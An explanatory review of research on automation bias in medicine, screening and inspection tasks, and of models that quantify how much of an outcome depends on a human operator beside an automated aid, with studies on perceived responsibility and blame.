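Neither long lists nor interruptions significantly changed how often students made errors with incorrect alerts. Both kinds of error were slightly less common with long lists. Judging by the published *p*-values, an increase of more than about seven percentage points in either error is unlikely, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that this kind of complexity does not matter much.

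However, students without alerts did not miss significantly more dangerous medicines on long lists than on short ones either. The researchers had made the task longer without making the dangerous medicine much harder to find. They suggest that the lists may have differed too little in complexity, since students missed about half of the dangerous medicines even on short lists.

In 2007, Bailey and Scerbo found that complexity did make people worse at monitoring automation. Their easier task used gauges with the critical zones marked, while the harder one showed only numbers, so people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. This made each check harder, whereas a longer list of medicines mainly increased the number of checks. Results for difficulty vary in medicine too. In a 2014 study by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, general practitioners' unaided decisions were less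 accurate in difficult cases than in moderately difficult ones, but difficulty did not affect their commission errors.

The result of the interruption test applies only to students who were already checking drug information. The interruption appeared only while a student was viewing that information, so the researchers excluded students who never opened the reference, including 36 of the 120 in the interrupted scenario without alerts. The task was also easy to resume because the half-finished order stayed on the screen. A doctor called away to another patient has less help in remembering what they were about to check.

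### What the students looked up

The prescribing system recorded which references each student opened and for how long. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* used these records to compare checking with errors in the scenarios without interruptions. Students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine 47 percent of the time when there were no alerts, 44 percent when the system correctly warned them about it, and 15 percent when the system failed to warn them. The alert system therefore reduced checking mainly when it missed the danger.

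Without alerts, the students caught 127 of the 240 dangerous medicines, 73 after opening the relevant reference and 54 without opening it. With incorrect alerts, they caught only 55 (20 with the reference and 35 without). Most of the loss came from students opening the reference less often, but that cannot explain the drop from 54 to 35, because in those cases a student could recognise the danger from their own knowledge. With the alerts on, students apparently also gave less thought to the list in front of them.

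Students who opened the relevant medicine reference still missed the danger 35 percent of the time without alerts, and 46 percent of the time when the system gave no warning. Those who made omission errors also spent a slightly smaller share of their time reading references, 24.7 percent compared with 28.4 percent. Some of them may have opened the right page but read too little of it.

These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of opening a reference. A student who already suspects a medicine is more likely to look it up and also more likely to leave it out whatever the reference says. The researchers think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. That is plausible, since the reference contained the answer, but they did not randomly assign students to open it.

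Students who used the references spent 33.6 percent of their time on them for short lists and 19.5 percent for long ones. But long lists took about twice as long to complete, a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds against 2 minutes 45 seconds, so students read the references for very roughly a minute in both cases, even though long lists had eight medicines and short ones had three. They seem to have spent a fairly fixed amount of time checking each list, yet they did not make more errors when that time had to cover more medicines. Perhaps they could tell which medicines needed a closer look.

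Individual students were not very consistent from one scenario to the next in how much they checked. Stable differences between them accounted for only 23 percent of the variation in the share of time they spent on references, so a general attitude to computers, or to one's own responsibility, could explain at most that much.

Without alerts, students made 137 errors that the experimenters had not planted, compared with 86 with correct alerts and 91 with incorrect ones. Many of these were wrong doses and medicines left off the list. The alerts may have freed students' attention for entering the orders properly. Alternatively, students without alerts may have left out more safe medicines because they wrongly suspected them.

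### More mental work, fewer omissions

Cognitive load is the amount of mental work a person does during a task. If overload causes automation bias, the students who made errors should have had the highest load. In 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera tested this with data from the same experiment. As *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports, they found that students who made omission errors had a significantly lower load than students who did not, and they found no difference for commission errors. The students found the long lists more demanding than the short ones, so the measure could detect a difference in the task.

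This seems to contradict Lyell and Coiera's review, which associated automation bias with cognitive load and suggested reducing that load. The two can be reconciled if load depends on both how much work the task demands and how much effort the person chooses to put in. A student who enters eight medicines without thinking about any of them has a demanding task but a low load. Making the task less demanding could help someone who is overwhelmed, but would do little for someone who is not trying to find the error.

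Low load fits the cognitive miser hypothesis. It would also fit social loafing, because someone who thinks the system is doing the checking has less reason to think hard. But finding the error may have raised the load, rather than a higher load helping students find it. A student who notices that a medicine looks wrong then has to look it up, compare it with the patient's history and decide what to do.

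### Omissions by readers who mistrust the tool

In breast cancer screening, specialists called readers examine X-ray images and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection tools mark areas that may contain cancer so that readers don't overlook them, but the reader still decides what each marked area is. Earlier studies had found that these tools helped on average or made no difference. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) report finding that one such tool reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others. This could happen even when the readers said they mistrusted the tool.

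They propose three main ways a tool could make a reader miss a cancer. The reader may search the image less thoroughly. The reader may also treat the absence of a prompt as a diagnosis, for example by reversing a decision to recall a woman after seeing that the tool marked nothing, which the screening rules forbid. Or the reader may start to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman whose images have no prompts.

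The last of these can be quite rational. Suppose a reader sees a faint shadow, thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is cancer, and would normally recall anyone with a chance above 3 percent. The tool prompts 90 percent of cancers and 40 percent of harmless shadows of this kind. If it does not prompt this one, the chance of cancer falls to

(0.05 × 0.1)/(0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.009,

or just under 1 percent, and the reader does not recall the woman. If this is one of the cancers that the tool misses, the reader has made an omission error that they would not have made alone. They have not stopped looking or handed over the decision. A screening programme can only recall so many women, and a reader who recalls more of the prompted cases has to become stricter about the others. The reader may well find more cancers overall and still miss this one.

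Prompts can also cause misses by taking up attention. Readers want to know why the tool has marked something, so they spend time on each false prompt. If the prompt for a real cancer appears among several obviously false ones, they may dismiss it too. Reliance on the tool can't explain such a miss, because the tool marked the cancer.

Alberdi and colleagues include diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of omissions. They suggest that merely having a tool available could produce it, as having a partner does in social loafing. They also think that readers may rely on a tool they mistrust when a case is very uncertain and they have no better guide, and they report some evidence of this for cancers that are hard to detect. They argue that an omission alone does not reveal its cause, and they do not estimate how common each cause is. A hospital might require readers to record a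 decision before seeing the prompts, which should stop them from searching less. But the extra step takes time, and it might not help if the readers' main problem is that they have become stricter about unprompted cases.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Time pressure is another kind of difficulty, and it should make people rely more on an aid if they lack attention. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested this with 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI was a working system that did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

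The AI's estimates improved the experts' average accuracy. Without the AI, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.55 percentage points at their own pace and 15.29 under time pressure. With the AI, the average errors were 11.74 and 12.23. The researchers also counted an estimate as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 25 percent tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. By this measure, the AI led to slightly more bad changes than good ones. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. In 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to the right side.

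The study's rate of 7 percent is these 38 cases as a share of all assessments. The rate must be higher among the assessments where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement. But people's estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and some experts would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without any AI. The researchers did not have a group repeat the task unaided, so they could not subtract such cases.

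Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, with 19 at the experts' own pace and 19 under the countdown. The errors were larger under pressure, averaging 27.79 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.42. The researchers gave only descriptive figures for this comparison. Because there were so few cases and the errors varied widely, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 21 points, even if the cases are treated as independent.

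They found stronger evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (keeping one's own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), average reliance rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54. But the scale ignores the direction of a change. If an expert first says 20 percent, the AI says 40 and the expert then says 10, the expert has moved away from the advice but still scores 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25. If people in a hurry give more erratic estimates, their scores can rise even if they don't rely more on the AI.

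More experienced experts relied somewhat less on the AI. Their reliance score was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience, for instance from 5–10 years to 10–15. Experts who were more confident about an image when judging it alone also relied slightly less on the AI, but those who were more confident when judging it with the AI relied on it more. They gave this second confidence rating after seeing the AI's advice, so agreeing with it may have made them more confident.

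### Difficulty, effort and checking as predictors

Objective difficulty, meaning what a task demands of anyone who does it, predicts errors in some of these studies, depending on what makes the task hard. People missed more of the automation's failures when they had to do other tasks by hand or remember the critical values, both of which made it harder to check the automation at all. Five more medicines, an interruption and a ten-second limit did not measurably increase errors. In the prescribing experiment, students always had time to look something up, but few did so when the system gave no warning.

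Perceived difficulty doesn't reliably predict errors or reliance on automation. The medical students found the longer lists harder but made no more errors on them. In the flight simulator, students who found the task easy made more commission errors, while the less confident pathologists relied slightly more on the AI. A task can feel easy because a person is good at it or because they are letting the computer do it, and a single difficulty rating doesn't show which.

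Self-reported effort did not predict errors in the flight simulator. Students who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked missed more defects than students who worked alone, but reported as much effort. People can work hard at something other than checking. Students who made omission errors had lower cognitive load, which suggests that mental work on the task does matter, but load did not predict commission errors.

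Actual checking was the most consistent predictor of errors, and the only one associated with fewer errors of both kinds in the prescribing experiment. Students who did not open the relevant reference followed a false alert 83 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who did. But checking is also the closest of the four predictors to the error itself, so it explains the least about motives. An unopened reference in the log could mean that the student trusted the system, thought checking was the system's job, or never thought about that medicine.

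## How much of the outcome depends on the operator

In the flight simulator, students who said the AMA let them off-load responsibility made more errors, but they may have been right that less depended on them. A person working with a machine that is nearly always correct usually has little to add. Whether it is a mistake for that person to feel less responsible depends on the kind of responsibility.

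Douer and Meyer (2018) separate role responsibility from causal responsibility in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Role responsibility covers the duties an operator has to fulfil, and causal responsibility is how much the operator contributes to the outcome compared with the machine. An airline pilot in calm weather has full role responsibility for a flight while the autopilot does nearly all the steering. Legal responsibility concerns who is liable, and moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. How responsible the pilot feels may not match any of these.

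### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility by how uncertain the operator's action remains once the aid's answer is known. When the operator has the final decision, the formula is

causal responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*)/*H*(*X*).

Here *X* is the operator's action and *Y* is the aid's answer. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the action, a measure of its uncertainty in bits:

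*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of action *x* and Σ means adding up over all possible actions. To find *H*(*X*|*Y*), the uncertainty that remains, one calculates the entropy of the action separately for each answer the aid can give. One then averages the results, weighting each by how often the aid gives that answer.

Suppose an inspector accepts half of all parts and rejects half, so that *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. An aid also calls half the parts defective. If the aid is weak and the inspector agrees with it 70 percent of the time, whichever answer it gives, the remaining uncertainty about the inspector's decision is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3), or about 0.88 bits, so the inspector's causal responsibility is 88 percent. If the aid is strong and the inspector agrees with it 95 percent of the time, responsibility falls to about 29 percent, and it would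 be zero if the inspector always agreed.

The measure captures only how much the operator adds to the aid's answer, not whether the addition is any good. An inspector who ignores the aid and tosses a coin scores 100 percent. One who examines every part carefully and always agrees with the aid scores zero, the same as one who never looks, so a low score does not prove complacency. The measure also assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time, although Saad and Meyer have extended it to changing situations in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*.

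We can calculate how much of the outcome would depend on an ideal operator, who knows exactly how good the aid is and makes the best use of it. This share depends mainly on the sensitivity of the operator and the aid, meaning how well each can tell the two kinds of case apart. In Douer and Meyer's example of a weapon system that needs human approval to fire, the operator's share falls below 20 percent once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator. The operator can veto any shot but seldom has information that would justify doing so.

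### What people contributed and what they reported

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the operator's calculated share of responsibility with what people did. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors who had to accept or reject items shown as rectangles. Forty percent of the items were defective. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. An automated aid gave its answer as a red or green square, and students learned after each item whether they had been right.

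Each student judged 100 items with a weak aid and 100 with a strong one. The experimenters varied how much the lengths overlapped, which made half the students weak inspectors and half strong ones. On their own, weak inspectors and weak aids could classify about 69 percent of items correctly, and strong inspectors and strong aids about 87 percent.

| Inspector | Aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Self-rated contribution (1 to 7) |
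|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The self-ratings put the four conditions in the same order as the measured shares, so on average the students had a fairly accurate idea of where they contributed more. But they seemed to judge this more from their opinion of the aid than from their own conduct, since in a statistical analysis of the ratings, that opinion accounted for more of the effect than their measured contribution did. Someone who assumes that a good aid leaves them little to do will often be right, even without noticing what they did.

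Weak inspectors with the strong aid rated their own contribution lowest, yet they contributed almost four times the ideal share. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and obeying the aid. The people who thought they mattered least interfered too much, which is the opposite of what diffusion of responsibility predicts. However, the task gave them constant feedback and plenty of defects to find. Douer and Meyer expect people to become complacent when failures are rare, but they did not test this.

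In a second experiment, 30 weak inspectors used two equally sensitive aids, one ordinary and one cautious. The cautious aid flagged nearly every defect, but also 65 percent of the intact items. The operator's calculated share of the outcome rose from 12 percent with the ordinary aid to 73 percent with the cautious one, and the measured share rose from 43 to 85 percent. About half of the cautious aid's alarms were false, so the operator had more to sort out. The operator's share therefore depends partly on where the designer sets the alarm threshold.

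The self-ratings came from three statements about how much the student had used and needed the aid. None addressed whether the student felt answerable for the result. A separate statement came closer to addressing this by saying that with this aid "a human remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, agreement averaged 5.9 out of 7 for the weak aid. For the strong aid, it averaged 5.0 among strong inspectors and 4.3 among weak ones. Douer and Meyer treat this as a rating of another person's responsibility. People seem to think a good aid reduces a human's responsibility without removing it, though "responsible" could mean either contribution or duty here.

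### How it looks to someone watching

An operator's supervisor may see the division of work differently. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the task with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair inspected the items while the other sat behind and watched. All the inspectors were weak, and their measured share was 81 percent with the weak aid and 49 percent with the strong one.

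The inspectors rated their contribution at 4.5 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one, a difference of 2.0 points. The observers' ratings were 4.2 and 3.1, a difference of 1.1. The observers noticed that the strong aid was better, but made less allowance for it than the inspectors did when judging the person's contribution. The inspectors were also biased, because they rated the weak aid below themselves although it was as good as they were.

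These observers watched every decision from about a metre away. A manager who reads about an accident afterwards has much less information. Douer and Meyer cite an earlier study of a factory control room in which managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the measure justified.

### A small share on average, a large one when the aid fails

Causal responsibility is an average over all the cases an operator handles, so it can be small even when the operator prevents every error the aid would have caused. Suppose an aid is wrong about one part in 1,000, and an inspector overrules it on exactly those parts. If accepted and rejected parts are equally common, the inspector's causal responsibility is about 1 percent.

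For single events, Douer and Meyer describe an older model that sets a person's responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action could change the outcome. If the AMA misses a gauge and the student could have caught it by pressing a button, *N* is zero and the student's responsibility is 1. If two operators must both press a button and neither does, *N* is 1 for each of them, because one press would have mattered only if the other operator had pressed too. Each operator's responsibility is therefore 1/2.

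The same operator can thus have a responsibility of about 1 percent over a year but 100 percent for the one failure that nobody caught. An operator who feels unimportant is right about the year as a whole, but wrong to conclude that checking is pointless, because almost all the value of checking comes from the rare failures. Neither number determines who deserves blame. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that existing methods tend to disproportionately blame whoever contributed more to an outcome.

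### How often an operator should check

Even an operator who takes the duty to check seriously has to decide how often to check. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because an operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and then show that the operator checked less often.

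A simple case shows how far the best rate can be from constant vigilance. An engineer has to walk to a remote pump to check it, which costs *c* each time. The pump's automatic controller fails *f* times per hour on average, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs *L*. If the engineer checks every *T* hours, a failure lasts *T*/2 hours on average before the next visit, so the total cost per hour is

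*c*/*T* + *fLT*/2.

The first term falls as the visits become rarer and the second rises. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(*fL*)).

If a visit costs $50, the controller fails once in 1,000 hours and an unnoticed failure costs $1,000 an hour, the engineer should visit every ten hours. Visits and failures together then cost $10 an hour, compared with $50.50 for hourly visits. But each failure will last five hours on average, and an investigator who learned only that the pump had stood idle for five hours might well call the engineer complacent.

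In the flight simulator, by contrast, students could check a gauge with a glance. Those without the AMA caught nearly every event and did not track significantly worse than those who had it. So the students with the AMA could probably have looked at the gauges more often without tracking much worse, which is fairly good evidence that they checked too rarely. But the experimenters never said how many missed gauge events were as bad as a given tracking error, so nobody can calculate exactly how often the students should have checked.

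*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to data from an earlier flight simulation. In its model, the best pattern of checking does not depend on how reliable the automation is, unlike in the pump example, where rarer failures justify fewer visits. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it at a higher cost, as the model defines cost. This is better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures, but it depends on the costs the modellers chose.

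### Whether people feel less responsible beside a machine

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Human-Robot Teams* (Brauckhoff and Kunold) cites a 2018 study by Ciardo and colleagues in which people who successfully completed a joint task with a robot reported a reduced sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions bring about what happens. A human partner may have a similar effect, though. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people divide money between themselves and someone with no say, deciding jointly with either another person or a machine. The type of partner did not affect how responsible or guilty they felt.

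Having a choice seems to matter more. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI blocked none, two, four or five of them. People with only one action left felt less morally responsible than the others, although they could still reject it. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six actions. An AI can therefore narrow people's options considerably before they feel less responsible.

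In the last situation, every available action led to a crash, yet people who had a choice said afterwards that they felt more responsible than people with a single option. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have avoided, since they also chose worse in the first nine situations. But an apparent choice may also be enough to make people feel responsible, even if it gives them no control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering overseers choices that make no difference.

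How a job is described can affect how much people do. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 400 participants a detection task with automation that either advised them or made the decisions under their supervision. The supervisors tended to contribute less to the outcome. This fits diffusion of responsibility, because supervisors may regard the decision as the machine's. Alternatively, they may have taken the description as a hint that the machine was good enough to be left alone.

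It is less clear that a weaker sense of agency makes people monitor worse. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the situation. Respondents generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. The study measured stated intentions rather than actual driving, but its results don't support the idea that restoring a sense of agency would be enough to improve monitoring.

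### Blame without control

Outsiders blame people even for outcomes they could not control. In the seven experiments of *Not in Control, but Liable?*, 2,668 participants judged accidents in which a vehicle injured a pedestrian. They held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis, although neither had any control over the vehicle. The title of *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* indicates that the same can happen to people who supervise a car's automation.

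*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* points out that such judgements may also reflect a person's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent harm, so they are not necessarily confused. Someone who chose to send a driverless car onto the road might deserve some blame even if they could not steer it. But an organisation can keep a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame, an arrangement that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". An operator in that position may be right to feel that little depends on them and still be held liable when the machine fails.
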